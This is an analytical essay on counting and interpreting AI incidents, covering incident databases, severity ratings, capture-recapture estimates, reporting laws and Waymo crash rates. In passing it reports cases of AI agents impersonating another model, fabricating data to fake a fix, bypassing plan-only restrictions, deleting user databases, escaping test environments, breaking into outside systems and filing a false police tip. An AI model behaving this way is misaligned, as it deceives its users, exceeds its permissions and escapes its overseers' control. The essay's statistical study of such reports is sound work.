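Most of these incidents did little lasting damage. In one, a user asked an agent to start Claude Opus, and when the agent failed, it pretended to be Opus for seven hours. In another, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug, then invented data to make the fix look real. The Observatory counts such misbehaviour whether or not it harms anyone.

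| Count | What one entry is | Who decides | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An event in the news that caused or nearly caused harm | Human editors | 362 incidents in 2025, and 148 new entries from May to July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles about actual or plausible harm | Language models | About 10 or 30 a day |
| Loss of Control Observatory | An episode of AI misbehaviour that someone posted on X with evidence | Language models, with people reviewing notable cases | 306 incidents in July 2026 |

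In August 2026 the Observatory announced that it had recorded more than 300 incidents in July. The OECD's software logged the news coverage as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

The same event can also appear in more than one count. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. This was the only incident to score 8 at the Observatory, and it is also incident 1373 in the AI Incident Database, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026).

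### Why the totals for past years keep changing

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, takes its yearly incident figures from the AI Incident Database. The count rose 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Our World in Data, which republishes the series, warns that the figures for past years may change because the database is still adding incidents from those years.

These additions can be large. Atherton, an editor of the database, dates nearly every event in the 148 entries from May to July 2026, and only 56 of the events happened in those three months.

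| When the event happened | New entries |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

The oldest entries include the wrongful arrest of a woman in Maryland in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on a facial recognition match. Some dates are probably approximate. Two events are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown day.

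The AI Index came out in April 2026, so its total for 2025 cannot include the 41 events from that year that editors added from May onwards. Assuming that the index sorts incidents by when they happened, adding those events would raise the total for 2025 from 362 to 403. Adding the four older events that date from 2024 would raise that year's total from 233 to 237. The recorded increase between the two years would then be 70% instead of 55%, even though no more incidents had happened in either year.

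The most recent year usually has the most incidents still to be added, so a small drop in its total may disappear once editors catch up.

Counting by entry date avoids the revisions, since editors cannot add entries to a past month. The database gained 20 entries in July 2024 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2024) and over 60 in June and July 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025). It gained 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 in the following three months. The monthly average rose from 20 to about 30, then 36, then 49. But these counts depend on how much work the editors did as well as on how many incidents occurred.

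After eight years, the editors also still constantly refine their criteria for what to include, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026).

### One editor's search in Kosovo

Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Reports of AI-generated videos around its election in June 2026 led Atherton to look more closely at the local news, then work backwards to find earlier incidents that foreign media had missed. Six of the fifteen incidents happened in 2025, including AI-generated videos of voters at airports, some supporting the politician Albin Kurti and others opposing him.

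The search, prompted by one person's curiosity about Kosovo, reversed the apparent trend in one category. Atherton sorts new entries into themes, and the number under political influence rose from 16 in the February to April batch to 25 in the next. Fourteen of those 25 came from Kosovo, and without them the number would have fallen to 11. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that AI was interfering in politics more often.

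Leaving out Kosovo does not make the comparison fair either, because Atherton had spent the earlier period searching other news sources in the Balkans, and that batch also contains incidents that an ordinary three months of work would have missed. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The search was still worthwhile because it preserved a record of incidents that hardly anyone outside Kosovo knew about, and it suggests that other countries have many more that no editor has looked for. But it also made the database harder to use for measuring change. Counts of software vulnerabilities have the same problem.

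### The Observatory's summer surge

The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to its report of 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the report in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News coverage described the increase as a near doubling, which is accurate but misleading.

June was an unusually quiet month. The Observatory's average peaked at 10.5 incidents a day in March, fell to about 5.3 in June, and rose to 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August, only 8% above the March peak. A few months of posts on X don't justify concluding that AI became more dangerous after June, just as they don't justify concluding that it became much safer between March and June.

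The growth in the Observatory's first five months is harder to dismiss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first screening, which might have increased only because people were discussing scheming more, grew by a factor of 1.7. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. More discussion alone therefore doesn't explain the rise in incidents. Models might have become more prone to misbehave, more people might have been using agents, or users might have been posting good evidence more often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not claim to know which.

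The Observatory's count also depends on who uses X. Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, according to Eastern Eye (2026), so misbehaviour by coding agents is far more likely to be counted than misbehaviour by, say, an agent that handles insurance claims. Users also have to notice that something is wrong, so successful deception is never counted. A fall in recorded scheming could therefore mean that models had become more honest or that they had become better at deceiving users.

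### Whether incidents are becoming more severe

A count would be more informative if each incident had a reliable severity rating. Researchers at MIT have tried to provide these ratings by using language models to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and rate the harm. According to the AI Incident Database, the scale has quantifiable criteria for harms such as injury, financial loss and property damage. MIT also publishes charts that anyone can filter to show only severe or catastrophic incidents.

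MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well people and models agree on these ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents and rated each incident on ten types of harm, so each reviewer made 100 ratings. They worked separately, used the same instructions as the models, and could not draw on outside knowledge.

Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. The measure is called quadratic weighted kappa:

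κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared gap between the two reviewers' ratings, so ratings of 1 and 3 count four times as much as ratings of 1 and 2. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared gap if each reviewer's ratings were shuffled at random. A kappa of 0.31 therefore means that the reviewers' disagreement was 69% as large as expected by chance.

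MIT attributes the disagreement partly to incomplete reports and partly to the judgement needed to rate severity. Reviewers can agree more closely on other tasks. Two experts who scored 52 posts for the Observatory, using its rubric for scheming, reached an agreement score of 0.70.

Several language models matched or exceeded 0.31 when MIT compared their ratings with a consensus that the two reviewers had reached through discussion. MIT concludes that models can approach the reliability of expert reviewers, though that reliability is low for severity. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average across five kinds of classification, but this figure doesn't measure whether its answers were correct.

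Ten incidents are too few to determine how well experts agree. Severity ratings of the same incident are related, since a reviewer who misunderstands a report may get several of them wrong, so the 100 ratings provide less information than 100 independent ones would. A larger study, which MIT plans to run, could find agreement well above or below 0.31.

A trend in severity can be real even when agreement is poor. If one model rates every incident and makes the same kinds of random error each year, the errors will mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of incidents. Errors that change over time are a bigger problem because they can look like a trend.

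Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the database. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined, according to Booth. If a model rates deepfake fraud as more severe than experts would, the average severity rating will rise as fraud becomes more common, even if no type of incident has become worse. MIT's pilot included only one or two incidents from each of seven broad areas of risk, too few to detect such a bias.

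The ratings also change. *Incident Tracker* (2025), a notice of changes, records that in June 2025 the tracker replaced its 0 to 10 severity scale with a 1 to 5 scale and re-rated every incident. MIT now plans to reclassify the whole database with a different model. Re-rating every incident is the right approach because it keeps the years comparable, but the trend may look different after each revision.

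For now, a modest rise in the share of severe incidents is very weak evidence that AI harms are getting worse. A large rise would be stronger evidence, particularly if the researchers hid the dates from the model and had several experts check a sample from every year.

The Observatory made a claim of this kind in August, when its researchers said that a growing proportion of incidents showed more severe signs of deception, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). If the claim relies on the Observatory's scores out of 9, a further problem is that those scores depend on the quality of the evidence as well as on the behaviour, so the same behaviour can get a higher score if the screenshot is clearer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the scores for deciding which cases to investigate first, and say they are not an absolute measure of severity.

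Counting deaths or money lost would require less judgement about severity but would still require judgement about causes. Eleven of the new entries from May to July 2026 concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. They include suicides, killings and a mass shooting, which are clearly serious, but it remains uncertain how much the chatbots contributed. All eleven titles contain "alleged", "allegedly" or "reportedly".

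### What raw counts are good for

Incident records are much better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at showing how common it is, because a single well-documented case can be enough to show that it exists. Before the Observatory, most of the evidence for scheming came from experiments, and critics could argue that researchers had set up situations that encouraged it. The Observatory then found a report that Google's Gemini, while in a mode that only allowed it to make plans, got around the restriction by starting a second agent that had permission to change files. If the report is accurate, such behaviour can occur in ordinary use, even if it is rare.

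Several similar cases can give an early warning. In the spring of 2026, Atherton noticed a cluster of cases in which agents destroyed their users' data. A Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a Cursor agent deleted the one at a company called PocketOS, and Google's Antigravity erased a user's entire D: drive. Developers could see from these cases that agents should have to ask before deleting data, even without knowing how often such accidents happen.

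The records can also reveal smaller patterns of failure that engineers can fix. In March 2026, delivery robots from two different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago within two days of each other. One robot had reportedly failed to detect the glass.

Raw counts are a poor basis for ranking companies. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth. When a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, reporters can name Meta, but they often cannot identify the tool that made the video. Raw counts will therefore make companies look worse if their products are easier to identify.

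Raw counts also cannot show whether total harm is rising, because they leave out severity and depend on what becomes public. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving their models. By then, the AI Incident Database had reached about incident number 1,700 after eight years of work. If the two companies published their records, the public total could rise more than tenfold even if no new incidents occurred.

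## Telling more harm from more reporting

The number of incidents in a record equals the number that happened multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the share of incidents that get recorded. If the count doubles, there may have been twice as many incidents, or people may have become twice as likely to report them, and the count alone doesn't show which. Public health agencies face the same problem, since recorded cases of a disease rise when more people take a test for it. Some of their methods also work for AI.

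### Treating incidents like a disease

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) judge which of six phases each type of AI harm has reached, rather than calculate its exact risk, which they consider impossible with current reporting. Governments did something similar during COVID-19, when they had to make decisions despite unreliable case counts.

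| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and few relative to use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents settle at a persistently high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
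| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

A harm can also move backwards, for example if a safeguard stops working.

Before assigning a phase, Abraham and colleagues scale up the incident counts for recent months to allow for late reports. If a database usually records half of all incidents within three months, 20 recorded incidents from the last three months suggest about 40. They then divide the count by a measure of AI use, and estimate from Google search data how much of any rise comes from public attention.

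The publicity correction can remove real harm from the estimate. A wave of deepfake fraud makes people search for "deepfake", so a method that subtracts the effect of searches may also subtract some of the fraud.

Statistical software then sorts the months into phases. Abraham and colleagues found the software inadequate by itself and want expert panels to make the final decision, with the statistics as one input. They did not convene a panel, but in two case studies they worked through the evidence as a panel might.

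### What experts could decide about self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test case because California's records of their collisions are close to complete. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage.

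The two records barely matched. From January 2019 to February 2025, companies reported up to 22 collisions in a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for late press coverage improved the match only slightly. When the same rules assigned a phase to each month in both records, the phases matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

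Abraham and colleagues then asked what an expert could conclude from the database without California's figures. They excluded Teslas, whose drivers are supposed to supervise the car, and set aside small trials in other states. They identified three turning points in the remaining reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023.

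These were changes in the number of driverless cars on the road. The experts could not tell whether each car had become safer or more dangerous. They had assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so incidents mostly follow mileage. That assumption is reasonable for working out when deployment grew, but it can't be used to test whether risk per mile rose, because it already assumes that such rises are rare. The exercise also wasn't a blind test, since the same paper analyses California's records.

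Expert judgement did correct one misleading result. The software had put self-driving cars in the rapid expansion phase as of February 2025. Abraham and colleagues concluded that there were too few incidents, and too much growth in use, to place them reliably in any of the later phases.

### What experts could decide about deepfakes

No regulator counts deepfakes, and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues instead approximated use by the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the website GitHub. They admit that their results therefore describe how reporting changed relative to the availability of tools, not relative to risk.

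The AI Incident Database contained 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The corrected count rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months, while the raw count did not surge until 2023. The shift still appeared after many changes to the method's settings, so it is fairly good evidence that recorded deepfake incidents went from rare to routine.

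It is much less clear whether anyone had the problem under control. The full six-phase rules classified the period after March 2022 as "endemic, mitigated" because the level was moderate and drifting down. Abraham and colleagues changed this to "unmitigated" because they judged that no intervention had been shown to reduce deepfake harm broadly. They may well be right, but the change rested on their knowledge of policy. A government deciding whether to add controls would care more about whether the harm was mitigated than about the date of the shift.

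Journalists want such verdicts even when the evidence is informal. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded

A government cannot work out from a phase how many incidents are missing from the record, but it can estimate the number by comparing two sources, using a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

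Suppose that one source has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The first source found 60 of the second source's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it found 30% of all incidents, and that 30% came to 300, there must have been 1,000:

Total = (first source × second source) ÷ number in both = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two sources together contain 440 different incidents, so an estimated 560 appear in neither. Because only 60 incidents appear in both, the true total could be between about 800 and 1,200 through chance alone.

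The method can also distinguish more harm from more reporting. Suppose each source records 50% more incidents the next year. If the actual number of incidents stayed the same and each source found a larger share of them, the overlap would more than double. If there were more incidents and each source found the same share as before, the overlap would grow by only 50%.

| | First source | Second source | In both | Estimated total |
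|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Year 2, only reporting rises | 450 | 300 | 135 | 1,000 |
| Year 2, only harm rises | 450 | 300 | 90 | 1,500 |

This works only if an incident's presence in one source does not affect its chance of being in the other. AI incident databases don't meet this condition because they draw on the same news. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen and newspapers cover 500 of them. One database contains 300 of the 500 and the other contains 200. Even if their editors work independently, about 120 incidents will appear in both, and the estimate will be 300 × 200 ÷ 120 = 500, which is the number of incidents that newspapers covered. The estimate would still be 500 if 10,000 incidents had happened and newspapers had covered only 500.

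As with cyber losses, an estimate that is too low can still show the right trend if the share of incidents covered stays constant. But if AI becomes a more popular subject and newspapers start to cover three quarters of incidents instead of half, the estimate will rise by 50% even if harm stays the same.

Estimates can also be too high. If editors fail to match 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the measured overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 1,500. Two databases that cover different countries or define incidents differently will also have a small overlap, even if each misses few of the incidents it aims to record.

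Insurance claims or calls to a complaints line, for example, would be a better second source because they do not depend on the press. Other industries already collect reports through many channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

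### Surveys and fixed duties

Another way to find unreported harm is to ask a random sample of people whether it has happened to them. The US National Crime Victimization Survey does this for crime, including crimes that victims never reported to the police. A survey on AI would have to ask the same questions every year.

In an invented example, a country has 250 million adults, and a survey asks 50,000 of them whether anyone has used a cloned voice to steal from them. In the first year, 200 say yes, which implies a million victims nationally. The police record 50,000 cases, so the reporting rate is 5%. A year later, 300 say yes and the police record 150,000 cases. Recorded cases have tripled, but the survey suggests that the number of victims has risen by half, to 1.5 million, and that the reporting rate has doubled to 10%.

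Surveys miss some harms too. Victims may not know that a voice was artificial, and people who were killed can't respond. Surveys also can't measure rare harms. If an AI system injures one adult in 100,000 each year, a sample of 50,000 will usually contain one victim or none.

For some rarer harms, the best check is data from a law that has required the same people to report the same kinds of events for years, as with self-driving car collisions in California. A rise in these reports is harder to attribute to publicity, though it can still come from stricter enforcement or more use. Few uses of AI have data like this.

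### What companies tell their investors

Company filings might be a useful second source because companies know about their own failures. To test this, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) linked 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to companies listed in the United States and searched each company's filings for the 12 months after the incident.

| What the filings contained | Incidents |
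|---|---|
| A disclosure of the incident itself | 4 |
| A related legal consequence, but not the incident | 3 |
| Only general warnings about AI risk | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The seven incidents in the first two rows mostly involved large costs or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for Cruise. Severity of harm made no detectable difference to disclosure, although seven cases are too few to rule one out. Of the 42 incidents in the most severe group, 40 had no substantive disclosure.

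This doesn't mean companies broke the law. They have to disclose events that would matter to a reasonable investor, and a scam advertisement on Facebook is unlikely to affect Meta's profits. More than half of the 307 incidents involved Meta or Alphabet, Google's parent company. The SEC's rule on cyber incidents had no equivalent for AI during the period Chincholikar and Chawla studied.

The study does not show that the reporting rate for all AI incidents is 1.3%, because every incident in it was already public. It also can't support a capture-recapture estimate, because the researchers searched the filings only for incidents they had found in the database. They would have needed to read the filings independently, list every AI incident, and then look for matches. The study does show that anyone relying on filings to track AI harm would miss nearly all the incidents that journalists had found.

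### What AI companies found in their own records

The largest group of unseen incidents may be in AI companies' logs. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in September 2026, including escapes from test environments and hijacked websites. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who expected the total to grow.

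Most of these cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. They include unsuccessful attempts, and some come from tests in which researchers tried to make a model misbehave. The number of cases also depends on how many tests the companies run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one such test, where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. These cases are a good reason to worry about control of AI agents, but adding them to a count of public incidents would make the total almost meaningless.

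On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Android Authority, this led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth incident in August, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

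Finding the same four incidents again suggests that few were missed, as a large overlap between samples does in capture-recapture studies. But the same company ran both searches, so both could have missed a kind of incident that its methods could not recognise. Charting the four incidents by disclosure date would make them look like an outbreak in the summer of 2026, though one had happened six months before the first search began.

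A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company considers much less severe. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic called the real-world impact of the cases it had found "minimal".

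One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

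Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". For 72 of the 81 days of delay, neither Anthropic nor the police knew anything was wrong. Faster reporting could have shortened the delay by at most nine days, and shortening it further would have required better monitoring.

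Anthropic did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request, which makes it harder for a database editor to check whether two reports describe the same event. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that a State Department official said a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 of them in August. Different databases could also reasonably count these as one incident or as 20.

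### What the law requires companies to report

New legal duties should eventually make counts of serious incidents more complete, but the main ones in Europe and California cover only a small part of what the databases record.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and major disruption | December 2027 or August 2028 |
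| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies were due to start reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for these systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as choosing job applicants and assessing borrowers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated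 products such as lifts.

California's law covers fewer events. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such an incident is a catastrophe; a loss of control of a model, or tampering with one, that injures or kills someone; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The state will publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027.

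The false murder tip would probably not qualify under either law, and neither would most of the tens of thousands of cases Mills described. Both laws count the reporting deadline from when the company learns of an incident, so neither would have penalised Anthropic for the 72 days before it noticed the tip. A low number in California's first summary will therefore be weak evidence that models are behaving well.

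A US federal duty to disclose AI security incidents could produce far more reports. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that on 9 October the White House's AI task force said AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Aydogan notes that the statement did not specify penalties.

Any new reporting duty that works will make recorded incidents jump even if no more incidents happen, and the count may keep rising for several years as more companies learn what they must report. Penalties can reduce voluntary reports. Wei and Heim warn that people stop volunteering information to a regulator that might fine them, and suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for imposing penalties.

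### Joining old and new counts

Statisticians can adjust for the jump if the old count continues for a few years after the new one starts. The overlapping years show how many incidents the new system records for each one the old system records. In this invented example, a new reporting duty begins in year 3.

| Year | Old count | New count | Joined series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | None | 320 |
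| 2 | 100 | None | 400 |
| 3 | 120 | 480 | 480 |
| 4 | 150 | 600 | 600 |

The new count is four times the old one in both years of overlap, so multiplying the earlier figures by four puts the series on the same scale. Incidents rose by 20% in year 3, but someone who switched from the old count to the new one without adjusting would have seen them rise from 100 to 480.

A single year of overlap is not enough. If the new count were four times the old one in year 3 and six times in year 4, companies would most likely still be learning to report, and it would be too early to join the two series. The ratio may also differ between types of harm. A law might capture nearly every injury from a medical device but very little fraud, so each type needs its own ratio.

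The methods behind the old count also have to stay the same, which is a problem for counts of AI incidents. The OECD has replaced its software once, and the AI Incident Database's editors keep refining their criteria. A new reporting duty could also raise the old count. Once governments publish official reports, journalists will write about them and editors will add those incidents to their databases. The ratio would then be too low, and the joined series would exaggerate the growth in harm. Editors could prevent this by marking every incident that first became public through an official report and leaving those out when they calculate the ratio.

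## Dividing harm by use

Even if every AI incident were recorded, the count would rise as people used AI more, so researchers divide the harm by a measure of exposure, such as users, tasks or miles. The choice of measure can determine whether harm appears to be rising or falling.

### Cybercrime and the growth of the internet

Security companies usually report cybercrime as a raw count or as a percentage change from the year before. *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (Jardine, 2015) argued that such figures exaggerate the danger because the internet is growing so fast. A city of 100,000 people with 1,000 violent crimes a year has ten times as many crimes as a town of 1,000 people with 100, but its residents are a tenth as likely to be victims.

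Jardine collected 13 measures of cybercrime, mostly for 2008 to 2014, and divided them by various measures of the internet's size. Two of the 13 were new software vulnerabilities and attacks launched from websites:

| Measure | 2008 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vulnerabilities | 5,562 | 6,549 | Up 18% |
| New vulnerabilities per million internet users | 3.56 | 2.24 | Down 37% |
| Web-based attacks | 23.7 million | 1.43 billion | 60 times as many |
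| Web-based attacks per million internet users | 15,160 | 489,757 | 32 times as many |

Dividing harm by use made the trend look better in all 13 cases. In six, the raw figure worsened while the rate improved. In another six, both improved, but the rate improved faster. In the last, the cost of detecting data breaches, both worsened, but the rate worsened more slowly.

The internet grew by every measure Jardine used, and dividing by a growing number always makes a trend look better, so it is unsurprising that all thirteen trends did. Only the six trends that reversed direction are informative. Jardine also counts web-based attacks as improving because their rate fell after 2012, although it was still 32 times as high in 2014 as in 2008.

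Some of the reversals depend on what one divides by. Jardine's figures for new flaws in web browsers give four different answers:

| New browser flaws | Change from 2008 to 2014 |
|---|---|
| Raw count | Up 175% |
| Per internet user | Up 47% |
| Per Google search | Down 16% |
| Per website | Down 51% |

Jardine preferred to divide by Google searches because they reflect how much people use their browsers. That is reasonable, but someone could also have made a reasonable case for dividing by the number of internet users, and would have concluded that browsers were becoming more dangerous.

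It isn't clear that dividing flaws by users makes sense. A robbery usually has one victim, so the same number of robberies in a larger population means less danger for each person. But a flaw in a popular browser puts all its users at risk, so if the number of users doubles, the flaw threatens twice as many people and nobody is safer. The same is true of a fault in a widely used AI model. Jardine would rather have divided by the number of programs in use, but nobody knows that number. Dan Geer has also objected to normalising, and his objection matters most for rare catastrophes.

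### Choosing a measure for AI

With a good measure of exposure, doubling the exposure would double the harm if nothing else changed. Miles driven come close to this for collisions. The harms also have to come from the same uses that the measure counts. For example, dividing every company's incidents by the number of ChatGPT messages would make AI look more dangerous whenever people switched from ChatGPT to a competitor.

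| Measure | Harms it suits | Who has the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up in one person, such as emotional dependence | Developers, which publish occasional totals | Ignores how much each person uses AI |
| Messages or conversations | Dangerous advice, or encouragement of self-harm | Developers | Treats long and short conversations alike |
| Agent tasks | Deleted data and unauthorised actions | Developers and the businesses that run agents | Tasks differ greatly in length and risk |
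| Computing capacity | Misuse of models on private computers, where nobody counts users | Chipmakers and cloud companies | The computing needed for a task keeps changing |
| Miles | Collisions | Vehicle operators and some regulators | Some roads are more dangerous than others |

Whether risk appears to be rising or falling can depend on whether harm is divided by users or by messages. If the number of users doubles in a year, each user sends three times as many messages, and the number of harmful replies quadruples, then harm per user doubles while harm per message falls by a third. A parent deciding whether a child should have an account would care about harm per user, while an engineer checking whether a new model gives better answers would care about harm per message.

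Counting tasks is a simple way to measure the use of agents, but tasks are getting longer, whereas a mile stays the same length. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, says that the length of task agents can complete by themselves is doubling about every four months. An agent that works for a day has many more chances to delete something than one that works for ten minutes, so harm per task could rise even as harm per hour of work fell.

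Dividing harm by the amount of computing can also mislead. Computing is commonly measured in tokens, the small units in which models process text. Models that reason at length before answering can use vastly more tokens for slightly better answers, and Google's token total includes the AI in its ordinary search results. Dividing by tokens would make AI look safer each time models began to reason for longer, even if people asked the same questions and suffered the same harm.

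### Waymo's miles and crashes

Driverless cars have a better measure of exposure than any other widely used AI system. Federal rules require their operators to report every crash in which somebody claims an injury. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also voluntarily publishes its mileage.

Waymo's fully autonomous mileage rose from 96 million miles in June 2025, according to Understanding AI, to 127 million in September, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 it had passed 271 million.

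Waymo's headline figures give the number of crashes it avoided, from which one can calculate the number it had. Through December 2025, Waymo had 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 81.69%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 666, and Waymo had 122. The same calculation works for crashes in which an airbag inflated.

| Miles driven through | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
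|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 | About 75 | About 0.78 | 34 | 0.35 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 122 | 0.71 | 48 | 0.28 |
| March 2026 | 220 | About 155 | About 0.70 | About 67 | About 0.30 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 183 | 0.67 | 80 | 0.29 |

The injury figure for June 2025 is a rough estimate that combines the 80% reduction Understanding AI reported with the human-driver rate Waymo used six months later. The crash counts for March 2026 are approximate because *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the reductions only to the nearest percent.

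Each row includes all of Waymo's driverless miles up to that date, so the totals could only go up. A fairer test compares separate periods in the same cities. This excludes Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) added to its analysis in the March update and which accounts for about seven of the injury crashes. In the other four cities, Waymo had about 101 injury crashes in the year to June 2026, compared with about 75 in all the years before. The estimated rate was about 0.61 per million miles, down from about 0.78. The number of injury crashes clearly rose, while the rate stayed low and probably fell.

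Waymo had more crashes as it grew, but whether it made the roads more dangerous depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same 271 million miles. Waymo's growth therefore prevented injuries if most of its passengers would have gone with a human driver, but it may have added some if they would have taken a train.

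An injury rate can fall without the cars driving any better. Waymo adjusts its figure for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its own cars go. Between the December and June updates, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco fell from 0.77 to 0.67 per million miles, but the human figure also fell, from 7.47 to 6.71, so Waymo's rate stayed about 90% below it. Much of the drop in Waymo's rate may have come from driving on easier streets.

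Crashes with serious injuries or deaths are too few to measure a trend. Waymo's figures imply three by December 2025 and still three by June 2026, though a few more may be uncounted pending police reports.

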